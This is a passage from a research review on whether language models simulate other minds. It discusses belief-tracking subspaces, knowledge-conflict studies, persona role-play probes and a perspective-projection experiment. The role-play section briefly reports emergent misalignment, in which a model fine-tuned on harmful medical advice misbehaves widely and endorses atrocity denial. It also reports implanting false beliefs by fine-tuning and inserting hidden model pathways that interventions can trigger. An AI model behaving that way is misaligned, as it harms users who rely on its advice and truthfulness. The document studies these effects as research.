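If models partly rely on picking the answer that doesn't match reality, they should make mistakes when a character's belief is true. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026) reports this pattern from a test of 17 model variants on 192 versions of stories in which someone moves an object. In half the versions, the main character sees the move. The last sentence either mentions a mental state, as in "John thinks the wine is in the", or describes an action, as in "John goes to get the wine from the". In both cases, the correct completion is the place where John believes the wine is.

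The table shows results for three sizes of the base model OLMo 2.

| Model | False belief: "goes to get" | False belief: "thinks" | True belief: "goes to get" | True belief: "thinks" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo 2 7B | 4% | 56% | 100% | 69% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 54% | 94% | 90% | 19% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 83% | 98% | 75% | 35% |

The word "thinks" helps models when the character is wrong and hurts them when the character is right. Kouwenhoven and colleagues point out that a speaker who knows the wine is in the cupboard would normally say that John knows it's there. Saying John "thinks" it's there suggests he may be mistaken. Models could have learned this association from ordinary text and applied it too broadly.

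The researchers then computed a "think vector" for OLMo 2 7B Instruct as the difference between its activations for the two kinds of wording, leaving out the scenario being tested each time. Adding the vector to stories with "goes to get" improved accuracy on false beliefs and reduced it on true ones, and subtracting it had the opposite effects. The vector seems to push the model towards the object's original location, whether or not the character saw the move.

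Anna's belief always differs from reality in the texts used to fit the routers, so a router could select "the colour that isn't real" without representing Anna's belief. The painting stories are some evidence against this, since Carol is right whenever she sees the last painter, and 7B models answered correctly whichever painter came last. But the researchers did not fit the belief and reality routers to those stories. A direct test could use the text "The cup used to be green. Anna believes the cup is red. In reality the cup is red." A router for Anna's belief should select red, and one for whatever isn't real should select green.

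### Could the subspaces be artefacts of the fitting?

All the evidence for the slot and the routers depends on learned subspaces, and intervening on these subspaces may change the model's answers through a mechanism that the model never uses without intervention.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved an extreme version of this point. Under fairly weak assumptions, researchers can match any network to any algorithm if they can use arbitrarily complicated functions to map the network's activations to the algorithm's steps. In one experiment, Sutter and colleagues got a perfect score with language models whose weights were still random. Steele and colleagues avoid this problem by using only linear subspaces.

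Intervening on a linear subspace can still be misleading, as *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) showed. Suppose part of a network's state is two numbers. The first varies with the input but has no effect on later layers. The second is always 0, but changing it would affect later layers. Copying the whole state (2, 0) into a run with the state (0, 0) doesn't change the output. But if we copy only the part along the diagonal direction (1, 1), the state becomes (1, 1). The second number is now 1, so the output changes, but through a pathway that the network was not using.

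Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, propose comparing each learned subspace with a copy of the whole state at the same place. In one example, copying the whole state at a single word moved the answer 9% as far as replacing the entire input did, while copying one learned direction moved it 86% as far. Across six models, learned directions had a larger effect than the whole state at 16,489 of the 18,221 places tested. Most of the excess came from the training objective, which rewarded larger effects. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained the directions to match the whole state's effect instead, the directions' effects came close to it.

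Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, added hidden pathways to four language models that were inactive on all the ordinary test prompts but that interventions could activate. On a pronoun task, when the pathways produced unusual activity in individual neurons, 81% to 100% of the successes of newly trained subspaces depended mainly on the pathways. Liu and Chen rarely saw such unusual activity behind successful interventions in unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models. In an unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, however, such activity accounted for about 30% of successes in one test at the final position, where the routers also act. That test deliberately kept the search away from the directions that carry the genuine signal, so it doesn't give an error rate for the routers.

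Steele and colleagues found that a slot fitted to beliefs also works for reality, while the routers stay separate. They point out that an arbitrary fit would be unlikely to produce this pattern. Their best evidence is the erasure experiment, because it copies nothing from another text.

But even erasure can create an artificial effect. In the two-number example, removing the diagonal part of (2, 0) leaves (1, −1), which again changes a number that should always be 0. Another of the researchers' checks failed in the Qwen models. Copying the belief router into a question already about a belief should have changed nothing, but it partly disrupted the answers. The researchers attribute this to slightly unusual activations in the source texts.

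Neither of their papers reports the comparison with the whole state, which would be especially useful for the companion study. In that study, a direction calculated as a simple average difference changed 58% of answers, the same as a random direction, while one learned direction changed 88% and four learned directions changed all of them. Steele and colleagues conclude that the model's real selector can only be found by learning it, but the numbers might be the same if the training had constructed an effect.

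An experiment by Prakash and colleagues gives the general design some independent support. They swapped whole vectors, with no learned subspace, and found that vectors from the middle layers selected a drink without carrying one over from the source prompt. However, these vectors selected the drink by order of mention, so the result does not confirm that a selector distinguishes belief from reality.

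### Simulation, suppositions or ordinary lookup

These findings count most clearly against a mechanism that represents only minds. The value slot holds facts as well as beliefs, the routers partly transfer to paintings and hypotheticals, and Sahin's heads respond to photographs. A theory-theorist could answer that the relevant theory covers representations in general, all of which can be wrong or out of date. The model may still need knowledge about minds to work out that Carol believes what she saw.

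Nichols and Stich's hybrid fits the sharing more easily, because its Possible World Box uses the same format as beliefs and is used for more than mindreading. The models seem to have no separate place for suppositions, since the slot for the color Anna believes, blue, is also the slot for the real color, red. But Nichols and Stich's boxes stand for roles, and a router could give a value the role of a supposition without moving it.

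The simplest explanation is ordinary lookup. Language models must track which property belongs to which thing in almost any text, and *Mixing Mechanisms* describes several ways they do this. "Anna believes" and "in the painting" could just be labels the model uses to find the right colour, much as it uses "Carla" and "the cup" to find the coffee. Steele and colleagues suggest that their router may be close to the pointer in Prakash and colleagues' lookback, though testing this would require interventions on the attention heads' queries and keys.

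Simulation theory is compatible with the shared slot, but it also requires the model to reason from the selected value, not just report it. In a simulation of Anna, the model would reason from blue instead of red. Suppose the text adds that blue cups are for guests and red cups are for staff, and the question is who Anna thinks the cup is for. Copying the belief router into a plain question about who the cup is for should change the answer from "staff" to "guests". Nobody has reported this test. The companion study gives some reason to doubt that the answer would change, because in Qwen2.5-3B, intervening on a subspace changed the colour the model reported but not a conclusion based on that colour.

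The existing results also come from short, fixed sentences and fairly small models. The belief experiments used models with 7 or 14 billion parameters, and most tests of transfer between contexts used models with about 3 billion. Steele and colleagues found that larger models such as GPT-4o answer the same kinds of questions almost perfectly, but they had no access to those models' activations, so it is unknown whether the larger models use the same slot and routers.

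## Whether attributed and acted beliefs draw on facts stored in the weights

In the experiments so far, the prompt contained every colour, drink and milk that the model had to name. Simulation theory also predicts that the model uses facts stored in its weights when it attributes beliefs. Testing this requires a question whose answer depends on such a fact.

### What Tom thinks about whales

Suppose a model is told only that Tom thinks whales are fish, then asked whether Tom thinks whales have gills. The model has to take the false premise from the prompt, set aside its stored fact that whales are mammals, and use its stored fact that fish have gills.

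When asked whether Tom, who thinks whales are fish, believes they have gills, a model that reuses its own recall and inference will answer much as it does when asked whether trout have gills. For trout, it presumably gets from "trout" to "fish" and then to "gills", mostly through associations in its MLP layers. For Tom, "fish" would replace "mammal" in the model's representation of whales, and the same layers would supply "gills". Disabling the components that connect "fish" to "gills" should then spoil both answers. Editing the weights so that the model says fish have feathers when asked directly should also make it say that Tom thinks whales have feathers.

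A separate route would survive this damage. The model might have read about many people who call whales fish and learned a direct link between that mistake and a belief in gills. Or it might use a crude rule that someone who is wrong about whales will accept other false statements about them. That rule gives the right answer about gills, but even with unedited weights it would also predict that Tom believes whales have feathers, so a question about feathers makes a good control.

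As in Noor's case, a theory of belief that drew on the model's general knowledge would fail when that knowledge failed. The test can therefore rule out only a theory that contains its own facts about fish.

When a model reasons in writing, it is harder to tell how it reached its answer. A model may write that Tom thinks whales are fish, that fish have gills, and that Tom therefore thinks whales have gills. The middle step plainly comes from the model's own knowledge, but the argument around it seems to apply a principle about believers. The predictions above are therefore clearest when the model answers immediately, without reasoning in writing first.

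### A stored fact against a contrary statement

For several years, researchers have studied one part of Tom's problem, the conflict between a stored fact and a contrary statement. In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-2, a small, early model, prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". GPT-2 gave the stated answer, here "Google", in 96% of 10,000 cases.

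To follow the conflict, they converted the vectors at intermediate layers into word scores, a method called the logit lens. In the early layers, the signal for "Apple" was strongest at the word "iPhone", and the signal for "Google" was strongest at "Google" itself. Attention heads then carried both answers to the last position. Two heads accounted for about 70% of the total push towards the stored fact, mainly by lowering the score of "Google" rather than raising that of "Apple". When the researchers multiplied these heads' attention to the stated answer by five, the share of factual answers rose from 4% to 50%.

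In GPT-2, then, a contrary statement doesn't stop the model from recalling the fact. If the same holds when the question is about Tom's beliefs, "mammal" will still be active at the word "whales", and quarantine will have to keep it from affecting the answer later.

In *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-2 ranked the correct fact first for only 5,179 of the 10,000 prompts, even without the redefinition. After filtering out the rest, they confirmed most of the findings in GPT-2 and Pythia-6.9B. Heads were much less specialised in the newer Llama 3.1 8B, where one head strongly promoted the stated answer and many contributed to the stored one. The stated answer's score also fell markedly when the prompt didn't repeat the false statement word for word. GPT-2 may therefore have been finishing a repeated sentence more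 than accepting a premise, so its results are a poor guide to how a model would handle Tom.

Fouilhé and colleagues applied the logit lens to a wider range of models and found that the stored and stated answers separated decisively only in the second half of the network. They also tested each model's recall of the facts when nothing in the prompt contradicted them. Some smaller models that had seemed to follow the prompt over a stored answer turned out to have no stored answer. GPT-2 and the Pythia models up to 2.8 billion parameters, for example, could not name the author of any book in the test. A test with Tom needs the same check, because a model can't set aside the fact that whales are mammals if it hasn't stored that fact.

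Models may also have a general switch between answering from the prompt and answering from memory. *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (2024) reports a single direction in one layer that determines which source a model uses. The researchers found it in a fine-tuned model, but it also worked in other models of the same family without that fine-tuning. This switch resembles the router between belief and reality, except that one of its sources is the weights. Choosing one source would not be enough to infer that Tom thinks whales have gills. With only the prompt, the model would lack the fact that fish have gills, and with only memory, it would treat whales as mammals. It has to take Tom's belief that whales are fish from the prompt and then use what it remembers about fish.

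### Recall after "James believes"

Nobody seems to have traced how a model recalls a fact that it must supply itself when attributing a belief to someone. The closest work comes from Mechanist, a system of AI agents that designs and runs experiments on models' internals. *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang et al., 2026) describes experiments in which the prompt gives someone a false belief that contradicts a fact stored in the model. For example, James believes that the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles, when it is really in New Jersey. The model then completes a sentence about what James thinks or about where the final really is.

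In Pythia-1B, disabling one attention head in layer 4 cut accuracy on James's belief from 86% to 34%, while accuracy on reality stayed at 71%. Disabling three heads in layers 7, 9 and 12 instead cut accuracy on reality from 78% to 21% and raised accuracy on James's belief to 100%. Disabling random heads made little difference. The three later heads seem to stop the model from repeating "Los Angeles" when the question is about reality, much like the heads in GPT-2 that lowered the score of "Google".

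After 2,000 of its 143,000 training steps, Pythia-1B could report James's belief well, but its ability to give the real answer despite his belief developed later and more gradually. Reporting a stated belief may need little more than copying, which would explain why the model learned it first.

These results are weaker evidence that attribution is separate from world knowledge than they might seem. Mechanist excluded heads strongly associated with plain factual questions from its tests, so it was bound to find heads that matter more for belief prompts. The excluded heads might contribute to attribution too. James's belief is also always stated in the prompt, so the model never has to recall a fact to answer. It would have to if it were told that James believes the final is in Paris and then asked what language he thinks the local fans speak.

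Behavioural tests show that stored facts can interfere even when the model only has to repeat a belief. In *Belief in the Machine*, Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024) asked 15 models questions of the form "James believes that p. Does James believe that p?", where the answer is always yes. The models confirmed other people's false beliefs 80.7% of the time, but only 54.4% of the time when the user stated the false belief in the first person. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (2026) reports a follow-up with ten models in which accuracy on users' true beliefs ranged from 50 points above accuracy on their false ones to 14 points below, depending on the verb. Some of the errors may therefore come from a reluctance to endorse a user's mistake, even though the question doesn't ask for endorsement.

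A model that isn't biased by facts described in a story might still be biased by facts stored in its weights. In *The Curse of Knowledge in Language Models*, Yongsatianchot (2026) gave GPT-5 a story task on which people show the curse of knowledge. GPT-5 showed no such bias, putting essentially all its probability on the answer that fitted the character's belief. In Wang and colleagues' multiple-choice stress tests, the later GPT-5.4 correctly answered every question about reality but only 49% of those about a stated belief that contradicted a known fact. The two tests differ in more than the source of the fact, so they can't establish that stored facts are harder to set aside, but they do show that success with stories like Noor's doesn't guarantee success with beliefs like Tom's.

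### Combining a false premise with stored knowledge

A hypothetical question can have the same structure as the question about Tom without mentioning a believer. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?* (Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder, 2025) gives the example "If Paris were located in Italy, in which country would the Eiffel Tower stand?" The model has to override the fact that Paris is in France but still recall that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris.

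The main tests used yes-or-no questions about chains of causes, so guessing would score 50%. When the premise agreed with knowledge stored in the models, GPT-4o and GPT-5 scored between 90% and 100%. When the premise added something new, such as that heavy rain makes a boy called Timmy eat vegetables, accuracy fell to between 60% and 75%. When it contradicted stored knowledge, accuracy was close to chance. In one such item, the premise was that excessive rain causes deserts to expand, and the question was whether excessive rain promotes the growth of cacti.

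Fine-tuning GPT-4o on 160 worked examples raised its accuracy on new information to about 90% but barely helped with contradictions. Yamin and colleagues suggest that training for factual accuracy may make models less likely to accept a false premise. That could make hypotheticals harder than attributions, since a model that does not accept the premise that rain causes deserts might still report that Tom believes it. Both models are old, and a current model may well answer these questions correctly, but a correct answer would not show whether it reached the conclusion for Tom by its ordinary process of inference.

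### Reporting a value and reasoning from it

The companion study on mental spaces contains the closest internal test of that question. Steele and colleagues gave models a text with a coloured object and a sorting rule that sends blue and green things to Anna and red and brown things to Ben. The models could then report the object's colour or name its recipient. The researchers fitted one subspace to change the reported colour and another to change the recipient, then measured how each affected both answers.

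| Subspace fitted to | Qwen2.5-3B: colour changed | Qwen2.5-3B: recipient changed | Falcon3-3B: colour changed | Falcon3-3B: recipient changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reported colour | 100% | 0% | 100% | 49% |
| Recipient | 32% | 100% | 29% | 100% |

Qwen2.5-3B could report a new colour and still choose the recipient for the old one. The separation was weaker in Falcon3-3B, where changing the colour also changed the recipient about half the time. The two subspaces were far from aligned in both models, with average cosines of 0.11 and 0.17. A third model, Pythia-2.8B, could not apply the rule, so it provided no evidence either way.

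Process reuse depends on which premises the model reasons from. If Tom's "fish" reached only the part of the model that reports his belief, the model could correctly report that Tom thinks whales are fish but still infer that he thinks they have lungs. This could happen even if belief and reality shared a value slot.

The researchers intervened at layer 34 of 36 in Qwen2.5-3B and at layer 13 of 22 in Falcon3-3B, which may explain some of the separation. By layer 34, Qwen may already have computed the recipient, so a change to the colour would come too late to affect it. Falcon3 had more layers left to redo the inference, and its recipient changed more often. The two models also differ in other ways, so this explanation is only a possibility. Repeating the test at several layers of each model would show whether changing the colour earlier changes the conclusion.

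The texts also don't involve anyone's beliefs, since Anna and Ben receive things but nobody has a view about the colour. The model was given the rule in the prompt, whereas the link from fish to gills is stored in the weights. The result is a reason not to assume that controlling a reported belief also controls the reasoning that follows from it. It doesn't show that one can be controlled without the other when a model reasons from someone else's belief.

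### Playing a historical believer

A model that role-plays Charles Darwin in 1882 has to assert things that it otherwise treats as false. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black studied whether this changes the model's own view or only its words. They had Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B role-play ten historical figures and five typical inhabitants of an era.

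Each persona has 120 "era-believed" falsehoods that the person would probably have accepted, such as the claim that the luminiferous aether transmits light waves. These are matched by topic with 120 "era-false" statements that the person would have rejected. Both sets are false today, so any difference between them should reflect the persona.

The researchers induced the personas in four ways. The two lightest were a prompt describing the character and a set of up to 32 biographical questions and answers. Persona fine-tuning trained the model on 300 answers in character. Character training went further, using a short written description of the persona's outlook, comparisons between answers in and out of character, and the persona's reflections on itself. For comparison, they also studied emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples, here harmful medical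 advice, misbehaves much more widely.

The truth probes, which read the truth direction described earlier, were trained on 800 true and 800 false statements. The researchers set the average reading for false statements to 0 and for true statements to 1, then measured how far each kind of training moved the readings for falsehoods towards 1.

They also tested behaviour, using two tests adapted from *Believe It or Not* (2025), a study of how deeply models hold facts that researchers have implanted. In the challenge test, the model has already made the false statement in the conversation, and the user replies, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In the other test, the model gets a question whose answer depends on the statement.

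| Llama 3.3 70B | Persona fine-tuning | Character training | Emergent misalignment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shift of falsehoods towards "true" | 0.05 | 0.124 | 0.28 |
| Falsehoods defended when challenged | 14% | 62% | 56% |
| Falsehoods used in later reasoning | 35% | 70% | 82% |

The shifts in Qwen 3 8B followed the same order but were smaller, at 0.04, 0.089 and 0.15. After persona fine-tuning, Llama answered questions about its identity in character 98% of the time, so the small shift was not due to a failure to adopt the role.

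The last column is not a like-for-like comparison, because its shift of 0.28 concerns statements that deny historical atrocities or endorse the people who committed them, not outdated science. The size of the character-training effect also depends on the layer. Era-believed falsehoods moved towards "true" relative to era-false ones by 0.124 at layer 30 and by 0.201 at layer 56. Differences in training method and number of examples do not explain the gap between roles and emergent misalignment on their own, because the misaligned models still shifted more than characters trained with the same method and number of examples.

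Even with the lighter methods, adopting a persona lowered the probe's readings less for falsehoods the persona would have accepted than for other falsehoods. This held for all 15 personas under prompting and persona fine-tuning, and for 14 under character training. Neutral facts and biographical facts shuffled between personas did not reproduce the difference.

### Quarantined simulation or a change of words?

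The truth direction shifts only slightly when the model speaks as Darwin, which fits two explanations. The model may be treating Darwin's beliefs as pretend inputs and quarantining them, so that the aether affects what it says as Darwin but not its own view. Or it may simply be choosing words that suit Darwin.

The selective effect doesn't distinguish between them either. A simulation theorist could treat it as a slight leak of Darwin's beliefs through the quarantine. But the effect could also arise because a truth probe may partly track how expected a statement is, and talk of the aether is more expected from a Victorian naturalist. Sturgeon and colleagues found that the direction separating era-believed from era-false statements was almost exactly at right angles to the truth direction. This counts against the probe having detected only what the persona would say, although a plain cosine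 can't fully rule out overlap.

The behavioural tests are more informative. A simulator should normally reason from its pretend inputs, but after persona fine-tuning, Llama reasoned from era-believed falsehoods only about a third of the time. It also defended only 14% of the era-believed falsehoods, compared with 65% of the statements that the persona would have accepted and that are true today. Darwin would have accepted both, so a good simulation of him would have no obvious reason to abandon the falsehoods so much sooner. Llama's modern knowledge seems to have affected which of Darwin's beliefs it gave up. It often retracted a statement while still speaking in character, so it had not simply dropped the role. For persona fine-tuning, these results favour a change of words, or at best a simulation with poor quarantine.

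Character training is a better candidate for quarantined simulation. Llama used 70% of the falsehoods believed in the character's era in later reasoning, although their truth readings had moved only slightly towards "true". Simulation theory predicts this pattern, in which a model reasons from a premise it still mostly represents as false. However, the false statement was already in the conversation, so the model could have been staying consistent with the text.

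Character training may also have changed the model's own view more than the small shift suggests. The character-trained Llama denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model, and its truth direction had rotated to an average cosine of 0.40 with the original one. Only a probe fitted to the new model showed a drop in truth readings for facts that the persona's era rejected, which makes it harder to tell how much of the original view remained.

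How firmly a model holds a falsehood also seems to depend on how the model acquired it. In *Believe It or Not*, encouraging a model to scrutinise its beliefs lowered the truth readings more for prompted falsehoods than for those implanted by fine-tuning. This fits the idea that a prompted belief is a supposition the model can drop, but a model only following an instruction about what to say would probably drop the falsehood too.

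### Acting a belief and attributing one

Sturgeon and colleagues had models role-play Darwin but never asked them what Darwin believed. In role-play, a model speaks in the first person and has to stay in character from one answer to the next. When a model instead answers a question about Darwin, it speaks in its own voice and has to attribute the belief to him, and its next answer may be about reality. Role-play therefore resembles the middle of a simulation, without the final step of attributing the belief to the person simulated.

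Role-play most closely resembles Gordon's ascent routine, since a model playing Tom could just answer the question "Do whales have gills?" Goldman's version would still need the final step. But a model that can play Tom convincingly might still use a rule about mistaken people when asked what he thinks.

Comparing the two tasks in one model would show how closely they are related. The model would play Tom, who thinks whales are fish, and answer whether whales have gills. It would then answer in its own voice whether Tom thinks they do. If disabling the mechanism it normally uses to get from "fish" to "gills" disrupted its answer as Tom but not its answer about Tom, the model would be using its own recall to act the belief and something else to attribute it. If both answers failed, the next test would be whether changing the premise inside the model from "fish" to "mammal" changed both conclusions.

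## A direct test: mapping a character's situation onto the model's own

Two experiments, both run by Aoki and Kawahara, seem to have been designed specifically to test simulation theory inside language models. The larger is reported in *Testing Simulation Theory in LLMs’ Theory of Mind* (2025). They reasoned that if a model understands Noor by imagining itself in her situation, then its internal state while it reads about her should contain the state it would have in that situation. They looked for the second state within the first, changed it, and checked whether the model's answer about Noor changed too.

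The researchers used the BigToM stories, including Noor's, with two 80-layer models, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. Llama answered 198 of 200 false-belief questions correctly, and Qwen answered 196. They kept only the correctly answered questions, using four-fifths for fitting and about 40 for testing.

### Putting the model in Noor's place

GPT-4o mini rewrote each story in the second person. "Noor" became "you" in the story and the question, and "I" in the answer options. The researchers also removed the two sentences saying that the milk was swapped and that Noor missed it. The model being tested reads that it is a barista who fills a pitcher with oat milk, and chooses between "I believe the milk pitcher contains oat milk" and the same sentence about almond milk. SimToM, a prompting method from Wilf and colleagues, also leaves out what the character missed, but the model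 does the filtering itself after reading the full story.

A second rewritten version keeps the whole story, with "you" watching the coworker swap the milk. The researchers recorded the residual stream at the last position for each version, one layer at a time.

| State | Story | Right answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| x | Noor misses the swap | oat milk |
| y | "You" fill the pitcher, and nobody mentions a swap | oat milk |
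| z | "You" see the swap | almond milk |

They ran the stories for y and z twice, once with each order of the answer options, and averaged the results. This should cancel out most of the information about whether the right option was "a" or "b".

### The perspective projection

The next step was to fit a matrix W that turns x into y. The rows of X hold the third-person states for all the training stories, and the rows of Y hold the matching second-person states:

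W = argmin ‖XW − Y‖² + λ‖W‖² = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY.

This is ridge regression. The first term penalises errors in predicting Y, and the second keeps the entries of W small. The researchers set λ to 0.0001 and called W the perspective projection. For a new story, xW predicts the state the model would have in the character's place.

A good prediction would show only that the two states are correlated. To test whether the model uses the predicted state, Aoki and Kawahara looked for a new third-person state, x′, that stays close to x but that W maps close to z:

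x′ = argmin ‖x′W − z‖² + α‖x′ − x‖² = (zWᵀ + αx)(WWᵀ + αI)⁻¹.

A larger α keeps x′ closer to the original. They replace x with x′ at one layer and let the remaining layers run as usual. In the text, Noor still misses the swap, but under W the model's state now corresponds to having seen the swap. If the model answers questions about Noor from a simulated perspective, its answer should change from oat milk to almond milk.

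In the control, they used y as the target instead of z. Rearranging the formula shows what this controls for. The change to the state is

x′ − x = (z − xW)Wᵀ(WWᵀ + αI)⁻¹,

and the gap z − xW is the sum of z − y, the difference between the two second-person stories, and y − xW, the error in the map's prediction. The control contains only the error. Aoki and Kawahara therefore took the share of answers that flipped with z as the target, subtracted the share that flipped with y, and called the result the net intervention effect. It would be 1 if simulation explained every answer and the map were perfect.

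### A peak of nine answers

They tested every fifth layer at 11 values of α, or 176 settings per model. The table gives the lowest and highest net effect across the values of α at some of these layers.

| Layer | Llama-3.1-70B | Qwen2.5-72B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 35 | −0.10 to 0 | −0.03 to 0.03 |
| 45 | −0.05 to 0.18 | −0.03 to 0 |
| 55 | 0 to 0.17 | 0 to 0.05 |
| 65 | −0.05 to 0.05 | −0.10 to 0.10 |
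| 70 | −0.05 to 0.08 | −0.05 to 0.15 |
| 75 | 0 to 0.23 | 0 to 0.20 |
| 80 | −0.05 to 0.05 | −0.12 to 0.05 |

In both models the effect was close to zero in the early layers and peaked at layer 75. When α was very small, the altered state disrupted Llama so much that it output something other than "a" or "b", and when α was large, the change was too weak to matter. Aoki and Kawahara conclude that later layers may encode a simulated perspective and that simulation theory "may partially explain" how these models attribute beliefs. They acknowledge that the effect is far from 1 and that the models may also use other mechanisms, such as rules of thumb.

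With 40 test stories, a net effect of 0.23 is a difference of nine answers, and Qwen's 0.20 is eight. The lowest values, −0.10 and −0.12, are four and five answers in the wrong direction. The odds of getting a net nine answers by chance depend on how many answers the control flipped. If the real target flipped nine and the control none, the odds of a result this lopsided would be 1 in 512. If the real target flipped twelve and the control flipped three others, they would be about 1 in 57. Neither result would be very surprising as the best of 176.

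The settings are not independent, however, and some of the pattern is hard to attribute to chance. Both models peaked at the same layer, and Qwen's net effect there was at least 0.10 at five consecutive values of α. These five results come from the same 40 stories, so they are weaker evidence than five independent results would be. Elsewhere in Qwen, 15 effects were negative and 13 were positive. Llama's results were more consistent, with 46 positive settings and 16 negative ones. Something about the intervention at layer 75 probably does change answers, but the reason could be something other than simulation.

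### A poor map can look like a cause

*大規模言語モデルは他者の心をシミュレートしているか* ("Do large language models simulate the minds of others?"), an earlier paper by the same researchers published in Japanese in March 2025, illustrates one such reason. Its experiment used a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with 119 stories for fitting and 30 for testing, and altered every layer in turn rather than only one layer per test. The intervention and the control each flipped up to about 37% of answers. Without the control, the result would have looked like good evidence for simulation theory.

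Aoki and Kawahara concluded that errors in the map had confused the model and evened out the probabilities of the two options. They found no support for simulation theory, and warned that errors of this kind could mislead other researchers who combine probes with interventions. (The formula for x′ above also follows the March paper. The December paper prints W on the other side of x, which would apply the transpose of the fitted map, but this is probably just a slip in notation.)

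They also called for a larger and more varied set of stories to fit the map. The December experiment used the same benchmark and had fewer than 160 pairs of states for each model. Each state has 8,192 dimensions, so W has about 67 million entries. With so many more dimensions than stories, a matrix can fit the training pairs almost perfectly even if they are mismatched, with Noor's state paired with one from a story about a gardener. Only its performance on new stories is informative, and the researchers don't directly report how well W predicted the second-person states of the test stories.

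The control should correct for a poor map, but perhaps only partly. Each question has two options, so a model that abandons its original answer but still picks a letter will give the "true-belief" answer whatever the cause. Since W was fitted to predict y, its prediction is probably further from z than from y. The real intervention would then change the state more than the control does, which could flip more answers just by disrupting the model more.

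The two targets also differ in more than what "you" saw. The story for z is two sentences longer and mentions that almond milk went into the pitcher, while the story for y never mentions it. Moving a state towards z might make almond milk more prominent without changing the perspective from which the model answers.

### Too late for a simulation?

A simulated perspective should affect the model's answer before that answer is fixed, and it is probably fixed by layer 75. Prakash and colleagues traced Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a closely related model with the same number of layers, on BigToM stories. They found that the last token position held a pointer to the answer in layers 33 to 51 and the answer itself after layer 59.

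Their questions required a word as the answer, whereas Aoki and Kawahara's required a letter, which adds a step. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, studied that step in two smaller models. A linear probe could identify which option the models would choose as soon as they had read the last one, but it could identify the letter only later, near where the answer appears. When the researchers reassigned the letters, probes at the earlier position still tracked the chosen option but no longer tracked the letter. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) reports that one to three middle layers at the last position select the letter, and that later layers mostly raise its probability. If the larger models work the same way, a change at layer 75 acts on a letter the model has already selected, with five layers left to run.

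Averaging over the two orders of the options removes the simplest version of this worry, that the intervention copies in the other letter. But it makes the result harder to interpret as a change of perspective. A target that favours neither letter could make the model less likely to answer "b", but it could hardly make the model answer "a" unless the last few layers attended to the options again.

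Llama's results at layer 45 are more interesting for simulation theory than its peak because, going by Prakash and colleagues' results, the model has not yet retrieved the answer at that depth. The net effect there was 0.15, 0.18 and 0.15 at three consecutive values of α, and the total over all values of α was higher than at layer 75. However, the pointer that Prakash and colleagues found refers to the answer by its order in the story. Oat milk comes first in Noor's story and almond milk second, so the intervention might have changed "first" to "second" without any simulation. In addition, Qwen showed no positive effect at layer 45.

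### Two states, one process?

Even a large effect and a very accurate map would leave the central question open, because the model could represent the same content in both stories without using the same process. Both stories are about a barista, a pitcher and oat milk, and both questions have the same answer, so a linear map could be accurate whether or not the model simulates Noor.

Research on image classifiers shows that a successful map between two networks can be weak evidence that they represent similar information. In model stitching, researchers train a small connecting layer that feeds one network's internal states into the later layers of another. If the combined network performs well, they usually conclude that the two networks represent similar information. But in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) successfully stitched networks trained on entirely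 different tasks and kinds of data into image classifiers. Stitching also worked when they replaced the first network's internal states with clustered random noise.

It's also unclear whether y represents the model's own view. The second-person question is "Do you believe the milk pitcher contains oat milk or almond milk?", and the "you" in the story is a barista. A model could treat this barista as another character, and W would then connect two characters' beliefs rather than a character's belief and the model's own. A simpler comparison would use a story in which the pitcher simply contains oat milk, followed by a question about the pitcher.

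The test provides equally weak evidence against simulation theory. If the net effect had been zero, that could have been because the map was too inaccurate, or because the relation between the two states is not linear, a possibility that Aoki and Kawahara mention.

### A stronger version

Some improvements would need only more data and better controls. Thousands of stories with varied wording would give a more reliable map, and researchers could report how well it predicts new states. They could also choose the layer and the value of α on one set of stories and measure the effect on another. In their study of belief and reality, Steele and colleagues similarly decided before testing Mistral and OLMo how much overlap between the two routers would count against their being separate.

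The targets could rule out the simpler explanations one by one:

- A random target, scaled so that it changes the state by the same amount, would show how many answers flip through disruption alone.
- The state for a "you" who sees a change in an unrelated story would show whether the effect depends on the milk in the pitcher or on a general signal that somebody saw something.
- BigToM's control stories, in which the event is irrelevant, would provide a target of about the same length as z in which "you" still believe the pitcher contains oat milk.

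Adding a third answer option, such as soy milk, would help too. Disruption should make the model sometimes answer soy milk, while a real change of perspective should make it answer almond milk. Some stories should also mention almond milk before oat milk, so that the order of mention doesn't predict the answer. The test should then focus on layers before the model retrieves its answer. If the altered perspective worked there and none of the control targets did, that would be good evidence that the model uses something like a second-person state to reach its answer about Noor.

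To show that the model uses the same process, researchers would have to disable components, as in the test proposed earlier with the customer who has a nut allergy. They would use a second-person version of that story to find the attention heads and MLPs that the model needs to conclude that the drink is safe when "you" make it with oat milk. They would then disable those components and check whether this also spoils the answer about what Noor thinks. Even if it does, the two answers might not share a process, because some of the components will just read the options or output a letter, and disabling those would spoil any multiple-choice answer. Researchers should therefore also check that the model can still answer questions in the same format about something other than food.

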